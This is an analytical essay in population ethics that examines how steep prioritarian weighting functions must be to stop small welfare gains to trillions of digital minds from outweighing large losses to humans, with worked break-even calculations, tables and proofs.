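# Can giving priority to the worse off protect humans when digital minds vastly outnumber them?

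## Priority to the worse off, and the problem of very large numbers

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it. Utilitarians hold that the better outcome is the one with the larger total of welfare. Prioritarians also judge outcomes by adding up benefits across people, but they first give each benefit a weight that falls as the recipient's welfare rises. A few philosophers and economists had worked with the idea earlier under other names, but the sustained debate began with *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave at the University of Kansas in 1991.

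Parfit took his opening example from another philosopher, Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. He can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit put figures on the choice:

| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
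| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Moving to the suburb instead of the city would give the healthy child five more units of well-being and the second child one fewer, so a utilitarian parent would choose the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, and called choosing the city egalitarian. Parfit offered a different reason for choosing the city. On his Priority View, we favour the second child because that child is badly off, not because that child is worse off than the other. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

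The distinction matters when someone loses and nobody gains. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that reduces the better off to everyone else's level is in one way a change for the better, which many people find absurd. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. It does not apply to the Priority View, because on that view a loss that helps nobody is in no way better.

Each of Parfit's units is a roughly equal benefit at any level of welfare, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The welfare numbers already account for the fact that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Prioritarians make the separate claim that an extra unit of welfare itself matters less morally the better off the recipient already is.

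Parfit did not say how fast the importance of a benefit diminishes as its recipient becomes better off. He accepted that large enough benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off, and thought that we must use our judgement about what is enough. This seems a modest concession when only two children are involved, but with trillions of beneficiaries, a very small benefit to each could be enough to outweigh the claims of the worse off.

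### The formula and the axioms behind it

The standard modern statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) also uses, gives each outcome a score:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

Here w₁ is the lifetime welfare of the first individual, w₂ that of the second, and so on, and the outcome with the higher score is better. The priority function g is strictly increasing, so extra welfare always raises the score. It is also strictly concave, so each equal step up in welfare adds less than the one before. The slope of g at a given welfare level is the marginal weight, which is how much a small extra benefit counts for someone at that level. If g were a straight line, the formula would be utilitarian. Different concave curves give different rankings, so prioritarianism is a family of views.

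The usual argument for using a sum of this shape rather than some other rule rests on five principles. In the examples below, each list gives the welfare of the same individuals in the same order.

- Anonymity: two outcomes with the same pattern of welfare are equally good, whoever occupies which position. So (20, 10) is exactly as good as (10, 20).
- Strong Pareto: an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better. So (20, 11) is better than (20, 10).
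- Pigou-Dalton: moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their positions, is an improvement. So (7, 5, 25, 5) is better than (10, 2, 25, 5), since three units have passed from the first person to the second.
- Separability: people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. Suppose that (6, 6, 4) is better than (9, 2, 4). Then (6, 6, 70) must also be better than (9, 2, 70), because the choice leaves the third person's welfare unchanged in both comparisons.
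- Continuity: sufficiently small changes in everyone's welfare do not overturn a strict ranking. If (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), then (1 − ε, 3) is also better than (1, 2) once ε is small enough.

In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, Adler (2013) calls the Pigou-Dalton transfer "non-leaky", meaning that the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses. Real transfers leak, and how much leakage to accept depends on the steepness of g, which the principle alone does not determine.

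Anonymity and Strong Pareto are part of welfarism, the view that the moral ranking of outcomes depends only on how well off individuals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, Separability and Continuity must be prioritarian. Utilitarians reject Pigou-Dalton. They consider the two lists in the example above equally good because both add up to 42. Rules that weight people by their rank in the distribution violate Separability. Whether the principles are true is a separate question, and Pigou-Dalton in particular has its own literature.

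Leximin is the best-known rule that violates only Continuity. It compares two outcomes by their worst-off positions, then by the second worst if those are equal, and so on, so the worse off have absolute priority over any number of better-off people. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows the violation with the example used above for Continuity. Under leximin, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), but (1 − ε, 3) is worse than (1, 2) for any positive ε, however small.

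### Two standard families of priority function

To get numbers out of the formula one has to choose g. The most common choice is the Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(w) = ln w when γ = 1

An extra unit of welfare for someone at welfare level w has weight w^(−γ), where the priority parameter γ is a positive number. A larger γ makes this weight fall more steeply as welfare rises. With γ = 1, an extra unit for someone at welfare 10 counts ten times as much as one for someone at 100. With γ = 2, it counts a hundred times as much.

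Nagel's case illustrates these values. When γ = 1, comparing sums of logarithms is equivalent to comparing products, and the suburb is still the better choice, by 25 × 9 = 225 to 20 × 10 = 200. When γ = 2, the city is narrowly better. The switch comes at about γ = 1.88, so even in the example that introduced the view, a fairly strong priority for the worse off leaves the utilitarian answer in place. One should not read much into the exact value, since Parfit warned that his figures suggest more precision than there is. But concavity alone guarantees very little about any particular conflict.

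Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes the ranking an Atkinson function produces, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. Atkinson functions are the only prioritarian functions with this property, which is why Matthew Adler, a leading defender of prioritarianism, prefers them. But they need a meaningful zero and welfare levels above it. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, accordingly list the ratio scale and the degree of concavity among the choices that anyone applying the approach has to make and defend. The functions don't work for lives below zero, which are so bad that they are worth not living. Some values of γ leave g undefined there, and others produce perverse rankings. Nebel points out that with γ = 3, the moral total goes up when a person with negative welfare becomes even worse off.

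The Kolm-Pollak family avoids this:

g(w) = −e^(−αw), with α greater than 0

This function is increasing and concave at every welfare level, including negative ones. Its weights depend on the difference between two people's welfare levels, whereas Atkinson weights depend on the ratio. With α = 0.1, someone ten units below another person gets about 2.7 times the weight, whether the two are at 90 and 100 or at −10 and 0. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare does not change the ranking, so the position of zero no longer matters. The unit now matters, however, and anyone who changes the scale has to adjust α to match.

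Nebel proves that no prioritarian function can cover negative welfare and also rank outcomes the same way whatever the unit of welfare, as Atkinson functions do. Suppose one could. By Continuity, some loss of size w exactly offsets a gain of 1 starting from zero, so (1, −w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Since the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking, we can double everything, and (2, −2w, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Two Pigou-Dalton transfers, one unit from the first person to the third and w units from the fourth to the second, then give (1, −w, 1, −w), which must be better than (2, −2w, 0, 0) and therefore better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But we can also reach (1, −w, 1, −w) from (0, 0, 0, 0) by making the original trade twice, with two separate pairs of people. By Separability and Anonymity, the second trade is as neutral as the first, so (1, −w, 1, −w) must also be exactly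 as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

Nebel keeps prioritarianism and drops the demand that rankings stay the same when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number. He argues that this demand is based on confusing doubling everyone's welfare, which changes how their lives go, with restating the same lives in a smaller unit, which doesn't. For present purposes, either family works if every life is above zero, but the Atkinson formula is unsuitable if some lives are below zero.

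### Why digital minds might be numerous and cheap to benefit

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if such minds have welfare that counts morally, they could have very strong claims on resources. Several of their reasons concern quantity.

Digital minds could multiply quickly because software can be copied exactly and almost at once wherever hardware is available. A population that starts with a few expensive minds could grow exponentially until it reaches some other limit, and changes that take human populations centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Digital minds could also be cheap to run, since they need no housing, food or transport in the ordinary sense, and the price of computer hardware has fallen enormously over time. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations,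 the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Processors also switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans do. If subjective time is what counts, such a mind could live thousands of years in one calendar year.

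"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. The term replaces Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit had replied to Nozick that millions of lives are easier to imagine than a single life millions of times better than the best human one.

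Because g is concave, prioritarianism heavily discounts a huge welfare gain to one being, a utility monster, but barely discounts the same total gain when it is spread across a very large population. Suppose g is the natural logarithm and there are 8 trillion units of welfare to distribute. If they all go to one being who starts at 100, they add about 25 to the moral total, because the weight of each further unit shrinks towards zero as that being's welfare rises. Sixteen humans falling from 50 to 10 would outweigh that gain. If the units instead go one each to 8 trillion beings at 100, they add about 80 billion, because every recipient stays close to 100 and so no unit loses much weight.

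Priority to the worse off is more effective against some of the routes that Shulman and Bostrom describe than others. Running one mind faster adds welfare to a single life, and each further gain counts for less as that life gets better. Copying a mind creates new lives, if each copy counts as a separate individual, and the weighting starts afresh for each one. So of all the ways digital minds could come to dominate a moral total, priority to the worse off does least to limit the effect of reproduction.

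Estimates of how many digital minds to expect are speculative, though some are now structured. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems by outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. The highest figure in the main projections, about 284 billion for 2050, assumes that computing power grows at an optimistic rate and that digital minds use a thousandth of it. If they used roughly 3 per cent instead, there would be 8 trillion. Shiller expects demand to limit the number more tightly than computing power does, since most of these systems would exist to serve a limited number of people.

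In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans. They told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to count only minds with roughly human capacity for welfare or more. The median answers were one year for 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion, which is about 125 times the present world population. Answers varied widely, and even without the people who answered "never", the mean for a trillion was nearly 500 years. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously.

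Participants also estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years on, would belong to beings with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare. The median was 7.5 per cent and the most common answer was zero. These experts therefore mostly expect a crowd of beneficiaries rather than one giant one, though such forecasts may be unreliable.

### The standard case

Suppose, for example, that 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds already exist, a thousand digital minds for every human. Each human has a welfare level of 50, and each digital mind has a level of 100. A policy would raise every digital mind to 101 but lower every human to 10.

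| | Number | Change in welfare | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 50 to 10 | −320 billion |
| Digital minds | 8 trillion | 100 to 101 | +8 trillion |

The policy is a large improvement on an unweighted sum of welfare, because the total gains are 25 times the total losses. But each digital mind gains very little, while every human loses four-fifths of their welfare. This is an example of swamping, in which small gains to very many individuals outweigh large losses to far fewer.

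The case is stylised, and in practice a compromise may well make the choice unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if digital minds made the world astronomically rich, giving humans 0.01 per cent of all resources might satisfy most human wishes while taking almost nothing from the digital minds. But they also describe how ordinary institutions could produce the conflict without anyone intending it. If people and fast-copying digital minds received a basic income on equal terms, equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, and payments based on equal benefit would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

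Applying the prioritarian formula to digital minds extends it beyond its usual scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes the relevant population to be all human persons, notes that this is the usual premise in the literature, and leaves even non-human animals for future research. Including digital minds requires assuming that they have welfare, and that their welfare and ours can be measured on one scale, so that "100" means the same for both. Both assumptions are contestable, and without the second we cannot tell who is worse off. Because the minds are stipulated to exist already, we don't also have to settle whether a benefit to someone who would otherwise never have lived counts as a benefit.

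Anonymity applies to digital minds as it does to anyone else in the population. Adler and Treich describe that axiom as the expression of impartiality, and an impartial rule cannot favor anyone because of what they are made of. The weights protect whoever is worse off, which in the standard case happens to be the humans. If the starting levels were swapped, with humans at 100 and digital minds at 50, a steeper g would strengthen the case for favoring the digital minds. This could plausibly happen. Shulman and Bostrom foresee that economic pressure could lead to enormous numbers of minds that their owners run briefly and then delete, and such short lives might contain very little lifetime welfare. In Caviola and Saad's survey, a fifth of those who answered the question expected digital welfare to be negative on balance.

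At these welfare levels, though, priority to the worse off favours the humans. They start lower and fall further, and each further unit they lose counts for more. To reverse the result of the unweighted sum, the units a human loses in falling from 50 to 10 must count, on average, more than 25 times as much as a unit a digital mind gains near 100.

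## How steep the weights must be for a given number of digital minds

Take H humans, each of whom falls from welfare a to a − L, and D digital minds, each of whom rises from b to b + ε. The humans' losses lower the moral total by H × [g(a) − g(a − L)], and the digital minds' gains raise it by D × [g(b + ε) − g(b)]. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for D/H gives the break-even ratio:

R = [g(a) − g(a − L)] / [g(b + ε) − g(b)]

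The policy counts as an improvement if there are more than R digital minds per human, and as a change for the worse if there are fewer. Only the ratio matters, so 8 humans and 8,000 digital minds get the same answer as 8 billion and 8 trillion. This follows from replication invariance, the principle that copying a whole population any number of times does not change how two distributions compare. Every rule that adds up g(w) satisfies this principle.

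### Why every priority function gives way at some population size

R is always finite because it is one positive number divided by another. The denominator may be extremely small, but it is positive because g is strictly increasing, which makes g(b + ε) greater than g(b) for any positive ε. This holds whether or not g is concave. So for any fixed g, however steeply the weights fall, some number of digital minds per human is enough to outweigh the humans.

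The formula applies to Atkinson functions with γ of 1 or more only if the loss leaves humans above zero, because these functions have no finite value at zero welfare. Adler and Treich call zero a point of absolute priority, because the weight of a small benefit grows without limit as the recipient's welfare approaches zero.

The same result arises without digital minds. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, point out that any prioritarian view with finite weights lets trivial benefits to enough of the best off outweigh a significant benefit to the worst off. They find this feature, which utilitarianism shares, questionable. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station's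 transmitter room and is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should not make him wait, however many people are watching. If missing part of a match makes each viewer's life even slightly worse, making Jones wait gives the higher prioritarian sum once the audience is large enough.

The argument depends on fixing g first and then letting the population grow. If we know the population ratio in advance, then in the standard case we can always choose a g steep enough to protect the humans at that ratio.

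### The standard case

In the standard case, humans fall from 50 to 10 and digital minds rise from 100 to 101. The arithmetic is easiest with γ = 2, where g(w) = −1/w. Each human's loss is then 1/10 − 1/50 = 0.08, and each digital mind's gain is 1/100 − 1/101 = 1/10,100. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.08 × 10,100 = 808. The same calculation for other values of γ gives:

| γ | Break-even ratio R | Average weight of a unit lost, relative to a unit gained | Digital minds needed to balance 8 billion humans |
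|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 40 | 1 | 320 billion |
| 0.5 | 78 | 2 | 627 billion |
| 1 | 162 | 4 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2 | 808 | 20 | 6.5 trillion |
| 3 | 4,870 | 122 | 39 trillion |
| 6 | 2.06 million | 51,500 | 16,500 trillion |

The third column is R divided by 40, since each human loses 40 units for every unit a digital mind gains. When there are a thousand digital minds per human, the average weight at γ = 2 is slightly below the 25 needed to favor the humans. It exceeds 25 once γ passes about 2.12.

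Setting γ = 2 isn't enough because, averaged over the humans' whole fall from 50 to 10, each unit of welfare they lose counts only 20 times as much as a unit at 100. The first unit they lose, just below 50, counts about four times as much, and only the last, at 10, counts a hundred times as much. Applying the hundredfold weight to the whole fall would overstate the priority that γ = 2 gives the humans. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, warn about a similar confusion in debates about income. People often explain a parameter of 3 by saying that it is worth taking 8 dollars from someone to give 1 dollar to a person half as rich. That is correct only for very small transfers, so it can make the parameter seem more extreme than it is for large ones.

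The formula also distinguishes a single being that benefits enormously from a large number of beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom conflate the two, according to *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One being's capacity to benefit enters the formula through ε, and the number of beneficiaries enters through D. At γ = 2, raising ε without limit reduces R from 808 to 8 and no further, because this g is bounded above. Seven digital minds per human could therefore never outweigh the losses in the standard case, however good their lives became, while a thousand could do so by gaining one unit each.

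### Why the required γ grows so slowly

Solving for γ at larger population ratios gives:

| Digital minds per human | γ needed | Weight of a unit at 50, relative to a unit at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1 million | 5.66 | 50 |
| 1 billion | 8.88 | 470 |
| 1 trillion | 12.0 | 4,100 |

Multiplying the number of digital minds by a billion makes the required γ less than six times as large, because γ is an exponent. Adding 1 to it multiplies the weight of a unit at 10, relative to a unit at 100, by ten.

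We can turn this into a proof. Every unit that a human loses has a weight between a^(−γ) and (a − L)^(−γ), and every unit that a digital mind gains has a weight between (b + ε)^(−γ) and b^(−γ). It follows that

(L/ε) × (b/a)^γ ≤ R ≤ (L/ε) × ((b + ε)/(a − L))^γ

In the standard case, R therefore lies between 40 × 2^γ and 40 × 10.1^γ. Both bounds grow exponentially with γ, so the γ needed for a given R grows only with the logarithm of R. The bounds are loose. At a thousand to one, they place the required γ between 1.4 and 4.7, while the true figure is 2.12.

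For large γ, a better approximation is R ≈ 10 × 10^γ / (γ − 1). Almost all of the weighted loss then comes from the last few units above 10. Each thousandfold increase in the number of digital minds raises the required γ by slightly more than 3. The increase would be exactly 3 if the denominator did not also grow with γ.

The logarithmic growth of γ is less reassuring than it sounds, because it partly reflects how the Atkinson family expresses steepness. The weights themselves must grow in proportion to the population. At a thousand digital minds per human, the units that humans lose must count 25 times as much on average as those that digital minds gain. At a million to one they must count 25,000 times as much, and at a billion to one 25 million times. Someone who finds γ = 5.66 only a little less plausible than γ = 2.12 might judge these weights differently.

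The same logarithm appears when the gains are unlimited. Fleurbaey and Zambrano imagine people who all start at the same level, and ask how much one of them could have to give up so that others can gain without limit. For γ above 1, the victim always keeps a fixed fraction of the starting level. That fraction is 2^(1/(1−γ)) if one other person gains and 3^(1/(1−γ)) if two others gain. By the same reasoning, it is (n + 1)^(1/(1−γ)) if n others gain. With γ = 3, the victim keeps about 71 per cent if one other person gains, but only about 3 per cent if a thousand do. To guarantee the victim half of the starting level, γ must be 2 for one gainer, about 11 for a thousand and about 21 for a million.

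A stricter requirement follows from a result in machine learning. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study how to train a system whose behaviour affects several parties with different interests. They combine the parties' results using generalised p-means, which rank outcomes for a fixed population in the same way as Atkinson functions with γ = 1 − p. One of their lemmas implies that the p-mean of N individuals' welfare is never more than twice the welfare of the worst-off individual once γ is at least 1 + ln N / ln 2. For 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, that is about 44. A population a thousand times larger would add about 10. This γ is much higher than 2.12 because the bound must hold for every possible distribution, including one in which a single individual is badly off and everyone else is enormously better off, whereas in the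 standard case one in every 1,001 individuals is a human and the digital minds gain only one unit each.

### How much loss the humans could still suffer

A γ just high enough to block the standard case still allows policies that leave humans far below 50. At γ = 2.12 and a thousand digital minds per human, the standard policy fails because it would take humans down to 10, but a policy that took them down to 11 and gave the digital minds the same benefit would still count as an improvement.

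Ruling out smaller losses requires much steeper weights. If there are still a thousand digital minds for each human, and each digital mind still gains one unit, ruling out a fall from 50 to 20 for each human requires a γ of about 2.95, and ruling out a fall from 50 to 40 requires about 5.64. Ruling out a loss of a single unit requires about 9.8, because a unit lost by a human at 50 must then count a thousand times as much as a unit gained by a digital mind at 100.

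Steeper Atkinson weights concentrate protection at the lowest welfare levels. When humans fall from 50 to 10, the drop from 20 to 10 makes up 62.5 per cent of the weighted loss with γ = 2 and 97 per cent with γ = 6. The break-even ratio can therefore be enormous for a catastrophic loss but modest for a serious one. At γ = 6, it takes about 2 million digital minds per human to justify lowering humans from 50 to 10, but only about 1,350 to justify lowering them from 50 to 40.

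### Kolm-Pollak weights and the size of the gap

Under the Kolm-Pollak family, with g(w) = −e^(−αw), the break-even ratio in the standard case is

R = (e^(90α) − e^(50α)) / (1 − e^(−α))

The exponents 90 and 50 are the distances from the digital minds' starting level of 100 down to the humans' final and initial levels. As α approaches zero, R approaches 40, its utilitarian value. Protecting the humans requires an α of about 0.044 when there are a thousand digital minds per human, about 0.130 when there are a million, and about 0.212 when there are a billion. The required α grows logarithmically here too, since it is also in an exponent.

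At a thousand to one, the two families give the same verdict with different weights. Under Kolm-Pollak weights with α = 0.044, a unit at 50 counts nine times as much as a unit at 100, compared with about four times under Atkinson weights with γ = 2.12. A unit at 10 counts about 52 times as much as a unit at 100 under Kolm-Pollak weights and about 130 times under Atkinson weights, so the Kolm-Pollak function spreads its protection more evenly over the humans' fall.

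Under either family, a larger gap between the two groups protects humans better. In the next table, humans still fall from 50 to 10, digital minds still gain one unit each, and the ratio is still a thousand to one. Only the digital minds' starting level changes.

| Digital minds start at | γ needed | α needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.12 | 0.044 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.019 |
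| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.003 |

If digital minds were as well off as some of the more optimistic forecasts allow, even a mild priority for the worse off would protect humans when digital minds outnumber them a thousand to one. With Kolm-Pollak weights, raising the digital minds' starting level by d units multiplies R by exactly e^(αd). With Atkinson weights and γ = 2, making them ten times better off multiplies R by roughly a hundred. The difficult cases for prioritarians involve very many digital minds that are only moderately better off than humans.

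The Atkinson figures also depend on where zero is. Suppose the true zero is 100 units lower than we thought, so that humans fall from 150 to 110 while digital minds rise from 200 to 201. Nobody's gain or loss has changed, but the γ needed at a thousand to one rises from 2.12 to about 6.9, because the ratios between the levels are now closer to one. If zero is instead 9 units higher, so that humans fall from 41 to 1, a γ of about 1.4 is enough. Moving zero does not change the α that a Kolm-Pollak function needs.

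Adler and Treich suggest putting zero at or below the lowest possible level of welfare, though they grant that others may contest this. Shulman and Bostrom think we might be able to build digital minds that can experience misery well beyond the human range. If such minds are possible, the worst possible life is much worse than we used to think, and putting zero there would make the gap between 10 and 100 matter less. We can therefore infer little from a γ of 2 or 6 about how far humans are protected until we know where zero is.

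### When the digital minds are worse off

So far the digital minds have been better off than the humans are after losing L. Now suppose that even after gaining ε, the digital minds are no better off than the humans are after their loss, so that b + ε is at most a − L. Any concave g is at least as steep over the digital minds' range as over the humans' range. A unit gained by a digital mind therefore counts at least as much as a unit lost by a human, and R cannot exceed L/ε, the ratio a utilitarian would use.

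Making g steeper only makes matters worse for them. If humans fall from 50 to 10 while digital minds rise from 5 to 6, the break-even ratios are:

| γ | Digital minds per human at break-even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.05 |

At γ = 3, the humans would lose even if they slightly outnumbered the digital minds. At γ = 6, a gain of one unit for one digital mind outweighs a loss of 40 units for each of 19 humans. A prioritarian has no reason to see this as a flaw, because the digital minds in this example are the worst off. But someone who adopts a very high γ to protect humans is relying on a forecast that digital minds will be better off than humans.

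In an intermediate case, the digital minds start at 20, so humans begin above them and end below them. R is 40 with no priority, falls to about 32 at γ = 1.5, returns to about 41 at γ = 3 and reaches 148 at γ = 6. Moderate priority for the worse off hurts the humans because most of the units they lose come from levels above 20, where they are still the better-off group. The weight on their last few units makes up for this only at higher values of γ.

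As γ increases without limit, R grows without limit if the humans' final level is below the digital minds' starting level, and shrinks towards zero if it is above. We should expect this because Atkinson functions approach leximin as γ increases, and leximin ranks outcomes first by the level of whoever is worst off.

Small minds could bring about the unfavourable case on a huge scale. Shulman and Bostrom consider how welfare might vary with the size of a mind. If it grows more slowly than the resources needed to build and run the mind, creating vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources. Each might have very little lifetime welfare, even if its life went as well as it could. On a single welfare scale, a prioritarian has to count these minds as very badly off. With γ = 2, raising one of them from 0.1 to 0.2 would outweigh the losses of more than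 60 humans in the standard case. Anyone who finds this absurd might question whether a tiny mind with a good life is badly off in the relevant sense, but that would mean giving up the assumption that a single scale determines who has priority.

### A fixed gain for each mind, or a fixed total

All of these calculations give each digital mind a fixed gain, so the total gain rises in step with their number. The result is very different if there is only a fixed total gain, T, to share among them. With D digital minds, each rises from b to b + T/D, and the weighted gain is

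D × [g(b + T/D) − g(b)]

Because g is concave, it lies below its tangent at b, so this sum never exceeds g′(b) × T, where g′(b) is the marginal weight at b. Sharing T among more minds brings the sum closer to that limit, since smaller gains lose less weight. A larger number of minds is therefore not enough by itself to outweigh the humans.

In the standard case, the total is 8 trillion units, or 1,000 per human. With γ = 2, a unit at welfare 100 has a weight of 0.0001, so the weighted gain can be at most 0.1 per human. Each human's weighted loss is 0.08, so the digital minds still win. But once γ reaches about 2.13, the humans win no matter how many digital minds share the 8 trillion units.

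If the population of digital minds rises from 8 trillion to 8,000 trillion and each still gains one unit, the required γ rises from 2.12 to 5.66. If they instead share the original 8 trillion units, the required γ stays below 2.13.

For any given γ, humans could withstand a total gain of at most [g(a) − g(a − L)] / g′(b) units per human, however thinly that gain is spread. In the standard case, this limit is 40 with no priority, about 161 at γ = 1, 800 at γ = 2 and 4,800 at γ = 3. These figures are close to the break-even ratios in the first table because a gain of one unit is already small for someone at 100.

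The right model depends on what the digital minds receive. A software improvement that every mind can copy at almost no cost is close to a fixed gain for each mind, as is a legal protection that applies to all of them. Energy and hardware are different, because what one mind uses is not available to another. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if producers keep making more minds until each earns barely enough to cover its running costs, the population's claims to transfer payments could become, in effect, insatiable, although the resources to meet them would still be finite.

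However, the total welfare from a fixed stock of resources can grow as more minds share it. Suppose a digital mind's welfare gain is proportional to the square root of the resources it receives. Sharing the same stock among a hundred times as many minds then cuts each one's gain to a tenth but makes the total gain ten times larger. With enough minds, the weighted gain would pass any limit and the humans would lose again, though this would take far more minds than if each had a fixed gain. Minds that get more welfare from each unit of energy could have a similar effect. A fixed budget therefore protects humans at every population size only if the total welfare it produces stays below the limit that g allows.

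## What a ceiling, a floor or a threshold in the weights can stop

Steeper weights raise the break-even ratio but never make it infinite. Another approach is to change the shape of the priority function at its extremes. One can limit how much any individual can add to the moral total, let the total fall without limit as someone approaches zero, stop counting gains above some level, or give everyone below a line absolute priority over everyone above it. The last two options are not prioritarian in the strict sense, because each gives up at least one of prioritarianism's axioms.

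### A ceiling on each individual's contribution

Atkinson functions with γ above 1 are bounded above, so g(w) never exceeds a fixed limit. With γ = 2, g(w) = −1/w stays below zero, so a digital mind at welfare 100 can add at most 0.01 to the moral total, however high its welfare rises. One human's fall from 50 to 10 subtracts eight times as much. Once a human who started at 50 falls below about 33, the loss outweighs any possible gain to that digital mind.

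A ceiling fully protects humans against a single utility monster, though a function without one can protect them almost as well. With γ = 1, g has no upper bound, but it rises so slowly that one being could outweigh the losses of all 8 billion humans only if its welfare were a number with about 5.6 billion digits. With γ = 0.5, a welfare level of about 10²¹ would be enough.

The ceiling applies to each individual separately, so the total that digital minds can add still grows with their number. In the standard case with γ = 2, the ceiling protects humans only up to eight digital minds per human. With nine or more, the policy counts as an improvement if the digital minds' gains are large enough.

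| Digital minds per human | Level each must reach, starting from 100, to outweigh the human losses |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | No level is enough |
| 9 | 900 |
| 10 | 500 |
| 16 | 200 |
| 100 | 108.7 |
| 1,000 | 100.8 |

A few extra minds make a large difference near the limit. If there were nine digital minds per human, each would have to become nine times as well off as it started, but if there were a thousand per human, each would need to gain less than one unit.

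For other values of γ above 1, the largest ratio of digital minds to humans at which humans are safe from gains of any size is 10^(γ−1) − 2^(γ−1). This is 96 for γ = 3 and about 100,000 for γ = 6. With a thousand digital minds per human, protecting humans from unlimited gains requires a γ just over 4, compared with 2.12 when each digital mind gains a single unit. Kolm-Pollak functions are also bounded above. With α = 0.044, about what the standard case requires, humans are safe from unlimited gains only up to 43 digital minds per human.

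*On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* (Holtug 2007) assumes that under prioritarianism, a large enough sum of benefits to people at any higher level of wellbeing can outweigh any finite sum of benefits to people at a lower level. If g is bounded above, this holds only when the benefits at the higher level can go to more people.

### Unlimited weight near zero

Atkinson functions with γ of 1 or more also fall without limit as welfare approaches zero, so no finite number of gains elsewhere can make up for reducing a person's welfare to zero. The table gives the break-even ratio when each human's welfare falls from 50 to various levels and each digital mind's rises from 100 to 101.

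| Humans fall to | R with γ = 1 | R with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 162 | 808 |
| 1 | 393 | 9,898 |
| 0.001 | 1,087 | 10.1 million |
| 0.000001 | 1,782 | 10.1 billion |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

With γ = 1, the weight has no upper limit, but it becomes large only when welfare is already too low for it to protect humans much. Gains to two thousand digital minds per human could justify leaving every human with a millionth of a unit of welfare. With γ = 2, the protection is much stronger, but with a million digital minds per human, a gain of one unit for each digital mind would still justify reducing every human's welfare to about 0.01 units.

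This protection also has a drawback: one person near zero can dominate every decision. Suppose γ = 2 and someone has a welfare level of 0.001. Raising that person to 0.002 adds 500 to the moral total, enough to outweigh the losses of 6,000 humans who each fall from 50 to 10. If the person starts at one ten-billionth of a unit, doubling that level outweighs the same loss for every human alive. The person could be a digital mind, and a population with trillions of digital minds is more likely to include someone very close to zero. A measurement error of a thousandth of a unit could also change such a person's weight a millionfold, so we could have little confidence in the result.

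The point of unlimited weight could be moved to the level where humans most need protection. With g(w) = −1/(w − 10), no number of digital minds can justify taking humans from 50 to 10. But about 8,000 per human can justify taking them to 11, and the function can't be applied to anyone already at or below 10.

### Counting nothing above a fixed level

Suppose instead that g rises normally up to 60 and is flat above that. Raising digital minds from 100 to 101 then adds nothing to the moral total, while the humans' fall from 50 to 10 lowers it, so the policy makes things worse at any population ratio. The break-even formula no longer gives a number because its denominator is zero. Any cap above 10 and no higher than 100 has the same effect in the standard case. The simplest rule of this kind minimises the total shortfall below a poverty line.

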